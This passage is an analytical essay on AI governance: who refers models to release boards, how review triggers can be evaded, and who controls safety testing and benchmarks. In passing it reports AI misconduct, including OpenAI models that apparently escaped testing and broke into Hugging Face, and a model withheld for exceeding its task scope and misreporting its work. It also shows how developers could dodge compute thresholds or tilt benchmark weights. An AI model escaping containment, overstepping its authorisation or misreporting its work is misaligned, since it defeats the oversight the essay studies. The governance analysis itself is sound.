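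In a later experiment, Eavey and Miller (1995) found that agenda setters responsible for different subjects bargain with each other, and that the value of agenda control to them depends on the result of that bargaining. Having one working group draft a board's proposals on cybersecurity and another draft those on biological weapons might therefore divide power less than it seems to.

The evidence is mixed on whether controlling the order of separate yes-or-no questions changes the outcome. In the experiment in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committee members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals, and chairs who controlled the order used it to their own advantage. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. In Casella's *Agenda control as a cheap talk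 game* (2011), each member had one bonus vote to use on any question in a known series, and the chair's control of the order made no difference to the results. Both experiments put every proposal to a vote, so they don't measure what a chair gains by placing an item too late for the meeting to reach it.

Outside the laboratory, school budgets in Oregon were an unusually clean test of the setter model. Each district needed voters' approval every year to raise more than a certain sum. In Romer and Rosenthal's simplified version of the rule, this sum was a base figure derived from the district's spending in 1916, plus 6 percent for every year since. By 1978 the sum was about 37 times the base. Many districts had a low base, and often the sum was zero, so a rejected budget could leave the schools with nothing.

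Neither voters nor school boards could change what a district had spent in 1916. If officials had to compete for the median voter's support, that figure should make no difference to later budgets. If they could use the threat of closed schools, districts with a low 1916 figure should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the statistical test when they published the model, so their claim about Oregon was still a prediction. The Oregon rule does show that defaults as extreme as those in the table exist in practice. At the time, more than twenty American states used referendums to settle local school taxes and budgets.

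*Stalemate in the States* (Crosson, 2019) examines blocking power in American state legislatures, where some majority-party leaders control the voting calendar. It treats such a leader as an additional veto player, someone whose consent is needed to change policy. The release board's chair has the same power in the last column of the table, and can preserve any default from 0 to 6. Unlike state legislators, the board's members don't have parties and elections to think about, but a board that nobody can compel to vote could reach a stalemate in the same way.

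### Amending, refusing and reopening

A sceptic could still argue that agenda control matters little on a real board, because members who dislike a proposal can amend it, vote it down, or come back to the question later.

Amendment is the most effective of these defences on a single scale, where it brings every result in the table back to 6, but only if the chair lists the matter. It is weaker with several dimensions, because the amended plan can itself lose to another amendment, and the chair may decide who speaks last. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier model of spending bills by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, in which different people take turns to propose and the last proposer in effect dictates the result. A right to amend therefore protects members better if the chair can't close the list of amendments after her own. Members also need enough staff and information to write a workable alternative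 before the vote.

If a proposal is voted down, the default takes effect, so members' threat to reject it is more credible the closer the default is to what they want. If the default is far from what they want, they are bluffing, and an experienced proposer may know it. Members also find it harder to use rejection well when they are unsure what the proposal contains. Lupia (1992) gives conditions under which a monopoly on proposals, together with any degree of voter uncertainty, leaves voters with a choice between the default and the proposer's favourite, neither of which needs to be close to what the median voter wants.

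On the release board, this might happen if members could not tell how strict a developer's plan really was. He would have no reason to offer 4 if they could not distinguish it from 3. With a default of 8, a median member who guessed that the plan was really 3 would reject it, and the board would be left with 8, although both she and the developer would have preferred 5. With a default of 10, she would accept 3. Better information would help the majority in the second case and both sides in the first. (Models of informed but biased advisers deal with the related problem of when to believe what a developer reports.)

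Reopening a question can help either side. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extended their model to a setter who can exploit a series of elections. A developer who can come back next month may start with a very loose plan, since losing the first vote would only delay him. In the four-plan example, the chair could reach W because each decision could be revised.

However, the chair's advantage shrinks if members can reopen the question without limit. Ali and colleagues cite Diermeier and Fong (2011) and Anesi and Seidmann (2014), who studied versions of the same game with no final round and found that endless reconsideration severely constrains the chair. She does best with a moderate number of rounds and a fixed end, so she has a reason to create a deadline if there is no natural one.

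The release board's rule that a developer may go ahead after 30 days unless the board objects creates such an end. The release itself can also be final. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so the board can later reconsider its vote and tighten the conditions. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), the board can still reopen the matter, but it can't get the copies back.

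## Who decides that a model must be reviewed before release

A release board can only consider models that are sent to it. A developer can refer its own model, officials can ask for a review, or an automatic trigger can require one, for instance when tests show that a model has reached a certain level of skill at hacking. These routes overlap in practice, because developers usually run the tests themselves, and officials often hear about a new model from the company that built it.

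### The board that OpenAI and Microsoft shared

On paper, the Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft had an automatic trigger for reviews. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its later use in products. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft says the board's processes began in 2021 and that GPT-4 was among the models that went through them.

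Microsoft was testing a version of GPT-4 with users of its search engine, Bing, in India before the board had approved the model. On 23 November 2022, a user wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies he posted were genuine, but they resembled those that other users got from the new Bing three months later. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the test or what it had learned from it.

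The Indian newspaper Madhyamam summarises what a New Yorker investigation later found. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting where chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that the test had used GPT-4. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the episode among the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman for a few days in November 2023.

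If the thresholds were already in force, they failed because Microsoft, which wanted the test, was also one of the companies that had to act on them. A threshold triggers a review automatically only if someone with no stake in the release notices that a model has crossed it. OpenAI, which supplied the model, could perhaps have done this. If its staff did advise against the test, they knew about the plan and either could not force a review or did not try.

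The other episode took place inside OpenAI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports the sworn testimony of Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. She said Altman once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Her description of the board fits the Deployment Safety Board.

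Murati was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against Altman, OpenAI and others. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. If Molo and Murati were describing the same incident, her testimony supports only the claim about the false statement, because the model could still have been reviewed after Altman made it.

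Both episodes seem to involve versions of GPT-4, so they are easy to confuse, but different rules would have helped in each. Microsoft gave users in India access to a model without the board's approval. OpenAI could have guarded against this by refusing to hand over a model for public use until the board had cleared it. In Murati's account, an executive gave a colleague a false reason for not sending a model to the board. Requiring the lawyers to put every exemption in writing and send the board a copy would probably be enough to guard against that.

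OpenAI contested Musk's whole case, arguing that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of his company xAI (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, and that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers also got a former safety employee, Rosie Campbell, to say that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

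The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Because the verdict was about a time limit, it doesn't settle whether Altman misled Murati. Another court may yet examine OpenAI's record, since California's attorney general sued the company in November 2026 over allegedly deceptive safety claims and the risks its models pose to the public (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

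### OpenAI's own review chain

OpenAI now describes a longer chain of review inside the company. A model starts in research, where staff train and test it in sealed-off environments. It may then go to OpenAI's employees for practical work, and finally to outsiders. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, OpenAI commits to a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

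Two other bodies rank above the people who carry out these reviews. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the company's leadership can approve or reject them. The Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to the Dutch technology site Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

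The November post commits OpenAI to a safety review at every stage, but says only that decisions about a model "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. If a research team concluded that a new model was safe enough for employees to use, the team's manager could take that conclusion to the group but wouldn't have to. The wording doesn't specify who decides whether to refer a case, whether a member of the group can insist on seeing it, or whether the directors hear about it before or after employees start using the model.

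In an earlier document, OpenAI (2025) was slightly more definite about the directors' role. It gave the committee oversight of "major model releases", but someone still has to decide which releases are major. The company also promised the full board periodic briefings on safety and security. Directors can learn how well the system works from a briefing every few months, but it may come too late for any particular model.

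The chair of the Safety Advisory Group probably has a good deal of influence over which cases the group takes. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put all its safety governance under the group, whose leaders rotate after one-year terms (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Rotation makes it harder for one person to keep a subject off the agenda for years, but a staff member who has persuaded one chair to take a concern seriously may have to persuade the next one too.

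Capability thresholds should make some of these choices unnecessary. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. The framework lists other worrying abilities for research, such as deliberately underperforming in tests or undermining safeguards, but sets no such thresholds for them.

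The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much can depend on judgement outside these areas. In late September 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet AI executives, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, or for telling users what kind of work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on the trade-off that a model that keeps strictly within its limits may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up than earlier models.

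These faults concern how the model behaves, and none is a capability in the three areas with thresholds. Somebody at OpenAI therefore had to decide that they were serious enough to stop a product that was in one respect better than its predecessors. This is evidence that a developer can hold back its own model without an outside order. But Jain explained the decision without saying who had raised the problem, or whether the group or the directors had considered it, so outsiders can't tell whether the review chain worked as OpenAI designed it or a few managers happened to be careful.

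The directors also have a conflict of interest, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company from October 2026. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on the board of the for-profit company, which has investors to satisfy. This gives them less reason to look for cases that nobody has sent them, though they may still be willing to delay a release.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also do much of this work themselves. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) describes how all three companies had set up in-house systems to test models before and after release. Google DeepMind combines automated tests with specialist teams that try to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic warned that month that single-question tests may not reveal how a model behaves in a longer conversation. If Anthropic is right,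 a developer may decide in good faith that a model needs no further review because its tests were too simple to show otherwise.

### When officials choose

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 lets American officials see a model without relying on a company's internal committees. It left a group led by the National Security Agency to set the framework for the thirty days of early access, and in August the White House said it would keep this framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that officials may need to classify some tests, but argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether officials will want to review it. The agency's director decides which models the order covers, and nobody outside knows what evidence the director needs.

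Formally, companies take part voluntarily, because a president can't create a licensing system without legislation. But De Mooy thinks developers probably cooperate because resisting would leave them worse off. Events in the summer of 2026 gave developers good reason to expect that. An export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, although the government had published neither criteria for such an order nor a defined path to reinstatement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was available only to a limited group of customers for its first two weeks.

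Under the order, officials may look at a model before release, while under export control law they could stop Anthropic from offering models that customers were already using. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks now depend on such models, and Anthropic's customers had no warning that a government decision could cut them off. The thirty-day review is hard for a developer to refuse, even if the order itself contains no penalty, because the government that asks to see a model can also shut it down after customers come to depend on it.

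De Mooy also argues that the rollout of GPT-5.6 showed nobody had defined when the thirty-day period starts, on what grounds officials may extend it, or what happens when it ends. She wants the developer to be free to release the model when the period ends unless officials name a legal power to stop it and give their reasons in writing. The government would then have to act to prevent a release. This suits a developer with a harmless model, but it would also let a dangerous one through if officials were short of staff or the developer was slow to answer their questions. Pausing the period while the developer owes the reviewers information would remove part of this risk.

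Officials also control who may use a model in the meantime. About 100 organisations have early access, and the government has published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy fears that researchers, smaller companies and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate access. If she is right, many of the people most likely to find a fault and ask for a review won't see the model until its release.

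She compares this with older export rules for encryption and computer hardware. The government published the key lengths or performance figures above which a product needed attention, but kept its methods of assessment classified. Companies knew when they had to notify the government, and officials revealed little secret information. But a company that knows the figure can design a product to stay just below it. A secret criterion is harder to evade, but nobody outside the government can check whether officials have applied it equally to companies they like and dislike.

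Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body led by the United States to review AI models. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to thirty days before release, and this might later become compulsory. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, the body would test for cyber, biological and other dangers regardless of a model's country of origin. It would exempt non-frontier models from startups and universities, so someone would still have to decide which models count as frontier.

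### What happened when referral was optional: new drugs

American drug regulators have had a similar choice for decades, and researchers have measured how they used it. Before staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide whether a company may sell a new drug, they can ask an advisory committee to examine the evidence in public and vote. The vote doesn't bind the agency. Most committee members are outside experts, and some represent patients, consumers or industry.

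The FDA approved 482 new drugs from 2010 to 2021 and sent 114 of them, or 24 percent, to an advisory committee first. Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the share fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021. Those two years were probably not outliers, since the share was 55 percent in 2010 and 8 percent in 2020, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*.

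Part of the fall could reflect an increase in new drugs. According to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*, the FDA approved an average of 34 a year from 2011 to 2017 and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024. If the committees had kept reviewing the same number of drugs, the share would have fallen from 59 percent to about 40 percent, still far above 6 percent. The committees also met less often. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, counted 26 meetings with votes on new drugs in 2012 and 8 in 2021.

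The FDA kept following most of its advisory committees' votes, so disregard for their advice does not explain why it consulted them less often. Daval and colleagues compared 298 votes with the agency's later actions and found that it had followed 88 percent of them, a rate that changed little over the years. By November 2022, it had approved 97 percent of the new drugs that a committee supported and a third of those that a committee opposed. Approval usually came about two and a half months after a favourable vote, but the median wait was almost two years for drugs approved despite a vote against.

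A vote against a drug can therefore be a serious obstacle for officials who want to approve it, and they can avoid that risk by not asking for a vote. Joseph Daval, who led both studies, raised this possibility in Endpoints News' *Where did all the FDA adcomms go?*. More innocent explanations are that meetings take a lot of work, the pandemic disrupted the agency, and its staff may have become better at choosing which drugs they need advice on. The high rate of agreement is ambiguous too, since the experts may persuade the FDA or merely predict its decision. The figures don't settle which explanation is right, but they do show that officials who can choose whether to refer cases can almost stop doing so within ten years, while still treating the experts' advice as worth following.

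Requiring the FDA to give reasons did not prevent the decline. A 2007 law requires the agency to refer a new drug to a committee or summarise in writing why it did not. Congress meant this to secure public vetting, according to Citeline's *US FDA’s Breakneck Approval Pace Clashes With Advisory Committee Mandate*. But the agency could satisfy the law with very general reasons, and Daval complained that it doesn't really have to explain its choice. He and his colleagues wanted it to publish criteria for referral, so that anyone could check a decision against a standard set in advance. An AI regulator that only has to explain why it skipped a review could end up giving the same standard paragraph for every model.

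In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he "would like to get away" from committee meetings about individual drugs. He told KFF Health News that these meetings were redundant because the agency had begun to publish its drug rejection letters (*Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). He wanted the committees to discuss general questions, such as how best to measure whether a treatment for muscular dystrophy works. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that the public sees a letter after the agency has made its decision, while a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand. Other critics added that experts sometimes ask questions that neither the company nor the agency had thought of.

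In 2022, before he became FDA commissioner, Marty Makary attacked the agency for approving Covid boosters for teenagers without consulting its vaccine committee. But by September 2025, the FDA had held only seven advisory committee meetings since Trump's return to office, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the agency held no more meetings that year and went against the committee's vote in three of the seven cases, though seven cases are too few to show a trend in disagreement. Makary also held panels of scientists he had picked himself, and critics accused him of filling one of them with people who shared his views.

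Not all drug companies welcomed the FDA's move away from public advisory meetings. According to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, some had complained about the cost of the meetings, but several publicly asked for one, and at least three reported that the FDA had told them to prepare and then changed its mind. A company that expects the experts to support its drug has as much reason to want a meeting as a critic who expects them to oppose it, but neither can put a drug on a committee's agenda without the FDA's consent.

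The FDA's own scientists examine every new drug, even one that skips the committee, and the agency has the legal power to refuse approval. An AI model that skips an optional review, by contrast, may not be examined by anyone outside the company. This makes the fall in referrals more worrying as a precedent for AI, although AI officials might behave differently if the public watched their choices more closely.

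### Automatic triggers and the cases they miss

A rule that sends every model of a certain kind to review would take this choice away from both developers and officials. The simplest such rule sets a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. An earlier federal threshold, California's bill SB 1047 (which the governor vetoed) and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, all use 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. The congressional bill would combine its threshold with independent audits, security tests and duties to publish information.

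Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, and outsiders can check that figure more easily than a claim about what a model can do. But De Mooy sees compute as a way to pick models for closer review, not as a measure of danger. Better algorithms get more out of the same computation, and a little further training can give a model new abilities. Some models also improve when they spend more time on each answer. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example of a very capable system that SB 1047 would have missed for this reason.

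Capability thresholds are closer to what a review board cares about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed one, and the tester is usually the developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for a single government-run project to build very advanced AI, therefore combines three triggers for reporting. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they had scaled up computation by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. The ability level that requires a report would be well below the one that requires a pause, so that the leaders had time to act.

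Such rules need more detail to cover minor updates to a released model, models that only the developer's staff use, and previews for a limited number of customers. The table includes a fourth trigger, OpenAI's rule that a model needs a safety review before it moves to a new stage of use.

| Trigger | Minor update | Internal-only model | Limited preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of training computation | Misses it if the rule counts the update separately | Catches it only if the rule applies to training as well as release | Catches it if the rule applies to previews |
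| Ability on a fixed list | Catches it only if somebody repeats the tests | Catches it if the tests come before staff use | Catches it if the tests come before the preview |
| Regular date, such as every quarter | Catches it, but perhaps after release | Catches it if the rule covers internal models | May come after the preview has ended |
| Move to a new stage of use | Misses it if the new version takes over the old one's approval | Catches it when it moves from research to staff use | Depends on whether a preview counts as release |

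Minor updates are a problem for any rule based on the amount of computation used in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American threshold, and then improves it five times with 4 × 10²⁴ operations each. If the rule applies to the total, the third update puts the model over the threshold. If it applies to each round of training separately, the developer can keep updating the model for years without a review.

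Rules based on relative growth have the same weakness. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, earlier versions of the developers' safety frameworks called for new tests at every doubling of "effective compute" at OpenAI, every fourfold increase at Anthropic and every sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms. If each version of a model has 1.4 times the effective compute of the one before, and the developer measures growth from the last version it tested, OpenAI's rule would have required tests at the third new version, Anthropic's at the fifth and Google DeepMind's at the sixth. At this rate of growth, a developer that compared each version only with its immediate predecessor would never have had to test under any of these rules.

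A version number is no better as a guide. GPT-6.1 Astra sounds like a small step from GPT-6 Astra, so a rule that exempted small steps might have exempted it, even though OpenAI decided to hold it back. A more useful rule would depend on whether the model's behaviour or abilities have changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, requires the company to revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or new connections to other software make it riskier. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company also considers at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. A duty to revise a report is weaker than a duty to refer the model to a board, though, because the developer can publish the revision without involving the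 board.

A review requirement that applies only to release doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Executive order 14409, for example, depends on the thirty days before release, which a company never reaches if it never releases the model. Such a model can still do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how a limited number of staff had used a model that works on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. The OpenAI models that escaped that summer were also still in testing when they broke into another company, Hugging Face.

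Staff use is risky partly because a company trusts its own employees with more access. They can let a model reach the wider internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese article on OpenAI's November post. OpenAI's stage rule requires a review before staff use begins, but it doesn't cover dangers during training, for which the company relies on isolation and monitoring. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence about how models behaved in smaller runs (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). No outside body had the duty or the power to refer the matter to anyone. An outside board could get that power if developers had to notify it before starting a training run above a certain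 size.

A rule that sends every model to review can overload a board. If the board needs two weeks for each model and can handle one at a time, it can review 26 a year. If 40 models meet the triggers in a year, it must either shorten the reviews or let somebody choose which models come first, and whoever chooses has much of the discretion that the triggers were meant to remove. De Mooy proposes using a simple threshold only as a first screen. Reviewers would then look at the results of dangerous-capability tests, changes after training, the number of people the model will reach and whether the developer plans to publish its weights. Most models could pass quickly, leaving the board more time for the few that need it.

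Limited previews are a hard case because developers have a good argument for them. A trial with a few hundred users can reveal faults that no laboratory test would find, and a board that required a full review first would lose that evidence. The forum post from India gave this kind of early warning in November 2022, when it described the sort of replies that caused a scandal the following February. But the users in India were members of the public, and the board that should have protected them had not approved the test. A rule could let a developer start a preview after a shorter review, provided the rule caps the number of users, requires their complaints to go to the board and treats the end of the preview as a new release. Without the cap, a company could call its product a preview indefinitely.

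## Who chooses what is tested

Once a model reaches a review, somebody still has to choose the tests, and this is an agenda decision because it determines which risks can appear in the evidence. For example, a release board may be able to discuss a model's score on a hacking test but have no result on whether the model lies about its own work, because nobody tested for that.

### Five steps in choosing a test

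1. Naming the risk. Somebody decides, for example, that the test is about break-ins to computer networks and not about fraud.
2. Choosing the measure. "Can the model break into networks?" might become forty exercises in a sealed-off network, with a success counted each time the model copies a certain file.
3. Setting the pass mark. Ten successes out of forty could be harmless or alarming, and somebody has to decide which.
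4. Granting access. The testers may get the model with its safeguards or without them, for two days or for two months.
5. Publishing. The result may go to everyone, to a few officials or only to the developer.

Choosing which risk to test is like putting an item on a board's agenda, and choosing the measure and the pass mark is like wording the question. Later decisions about testers' access and the publication of results can undo these choices. Testers learn little about what a model could do if misused from a version that refuses every dangerous request, and a board can't act on a result it never sees.

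### Who holds each step

CAISSI, the American testing institute, has little say over the first or last step. In June 2025, when it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named the risks it should examine. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, it was to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" allow for some other risks, but a test of how a chatbot affects children would be hard to include.

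The center's staff have more freedom over the measure. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, announced in May 2026 that evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests and that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Outsiders can try to influence the methods through a NIST consortium of about 280 organisations. It has a task group on testing and evaluation, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings or results.

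All five major American developers give the center early access, but only voluntarily (Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). In June 2026, White House officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments, though its internal testing continued, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had still not resumed publication in November.

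The center doesn't set a pass mark that has consequences, either. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, but the results apparently had little influence on that decision (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models Trump's June 2026 order covers and also sets the classified standard of cyber capability used to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the access to catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the evaluation standards.

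Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, but no direct regulatory powers. Like the center, it therefore depends on developers for access. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the center. This suggests AISI's work reaches developers and the public, although the developers write these documents and can choose what to include.

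| Step | CAISSI | AISI | Outside evaluator hired by a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk | Commerce Secretary | British government and the institute | Developer and evaluator, by agreement |
| Choosing the measure | Its staff, with other agencies | Its staff | Mostly the evaluator, within the agreed scope |
| Setting the pass mark | None that binds; the National Security Agency sets one for cyber capabilities | None that binds | Developer, if the result is to affect a release |
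| Granting access | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Publishing | White House, which has halted it | The institute, and developers in their own documents | Depends on the contract |

The last column is partly inference, because outside evaluators disclose little about their terms. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, on how fully they described the circumstances of the tests. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how the developer or client had chosen and paid them. Seventeen of the 20 reports contained nothing on selection and pay, including all four by the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research. These scores measure disclosure, so an evaluator with excellent access could still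 score 0 on access. But a board that receives a report without these details can't tell whether the evaluator left out a risk because it seemed minor or because the developer didn't want it tested.

### Joint testing: a seat without a say

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and the three joint testing exercises that an international network of government AI institutes had published. They looked separately at who designed each test (the harms, tasks, measures and scoring) and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it needed. Three researchers independently coded every African project using public documents, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They used labels such as "African-led", "partial" and "external" because numerical scores would have suggested more precision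 than the documents allowed.

Only two of the twelve African projects were highly independent, meaning that the team could choose, run, repeat and publish its tests without anyone else's approval. Both teams controlled the design of their tests and the resources to run them. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on somebody else's resources were at best partly independent. Adan and colleagues concede that this is partly true by definition, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests. One of the two highly independent projects, in South Africa, managed without outside funding by using university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. None of the twelve projects documented access to a proprietary model before its release, so their evidence came too late for a release decision.

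In the joint exercise of July 2025 on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform, supplied the guides for judging the answers and led the analysis. Kenya got a locally important risk onto the agenda, but it didn't control the scoring and had no documented right to repeat the test. Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili (the language Kenya's institute worked on).

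The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is the clearest example of a body with access but no say over priorities. In the same exercise, it ran cybersecurity tests directly on the models, but the published report doesn't mention it having any part in designing the tests.

The pattern holds across the exercises. The documents describe 22 roles in enough detail to compare. In all eight roles where an institute led an exercise or part of one, it also ran models. Institutes ran models in five of the other 14 roles. Wealth does not fully explain the difference, because Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model run in any exercise.

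Adan and colleagues argue from these cases that giving participants access without control over priorities, methods and publication can keep them dependent on the lead institutes. The records are better evidence of who did what than of this explanation. Published reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and Canada or Kenya may have preferred the roles they had. In an earlier exercise, the participants had discussed the harm categories together before Singapore turned them into tests. Adan and colleagues do propose a remedy that is specific enough to check. Each participant would get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring.

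### What control of a benchmark is worth

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers compare AI systems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that companies have a strong reason to influence its contents. In the paper's model, a score is the sum of a system's true quality, a systematic bias and a random error that grows as the benchmark becomes outdated. Testers learn most from a task that is about as hard as the best systems can manage, and less if developers have trained their systems on it.

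A company can then improve its score without improving its system. The weight of task j in the total is

ω_j = ω_j⁰ + λℓa_j

where ω_j⁰ is the weight without any influence, ℓ is the company's effort to influence the benchmark, λ is how open the design process is to such effort, and a_j shows whether the task favours the company. The more a good score is worth to the company, and the larger λ is, the more it gains from trying.

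Suppose a model scores 90 for resisting cyber misuse and 50 for honesty, and the pass mark is 80. With equal weights, its total is 70 and it fails. If cyber misuse counts for three quarters of the total, the model passes with 80. If the benchmark leaves honesty out, the model scores 90. Esposito and Zhang expect leaving things out to matter most in practice, since a benchmark's owner can choose which abilities and failures to include without changing any numbers afterwards.

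Pay records from micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation, cover more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals. The premium over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This suggests that people who can write hard test questions are scarce, although the data come from one platform and include training work as well as evaluation.

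Esposito and Zhang's paper contains no data on companies influencing benchmarks. They write that most organisations behind the leading benchmarks have ties to the developers through jobs, funding or access, but they don't give a count. Their argument about control is a plausible account of incentives, but testing it would require a record of which tasks companies had proposed, opposed or removed.

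They also distinguish secret questions from secret procedures. If testers publish questions they are still using, developers can train their models on them. Testers can more safely publish who writes the questions, how a risk gets onto the list and when old questions come off it. By this reasoning, the National Security Agency has good reason to hide its hacking tasks but less reason to hide how it chose them.

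### Keeping the specifications apart

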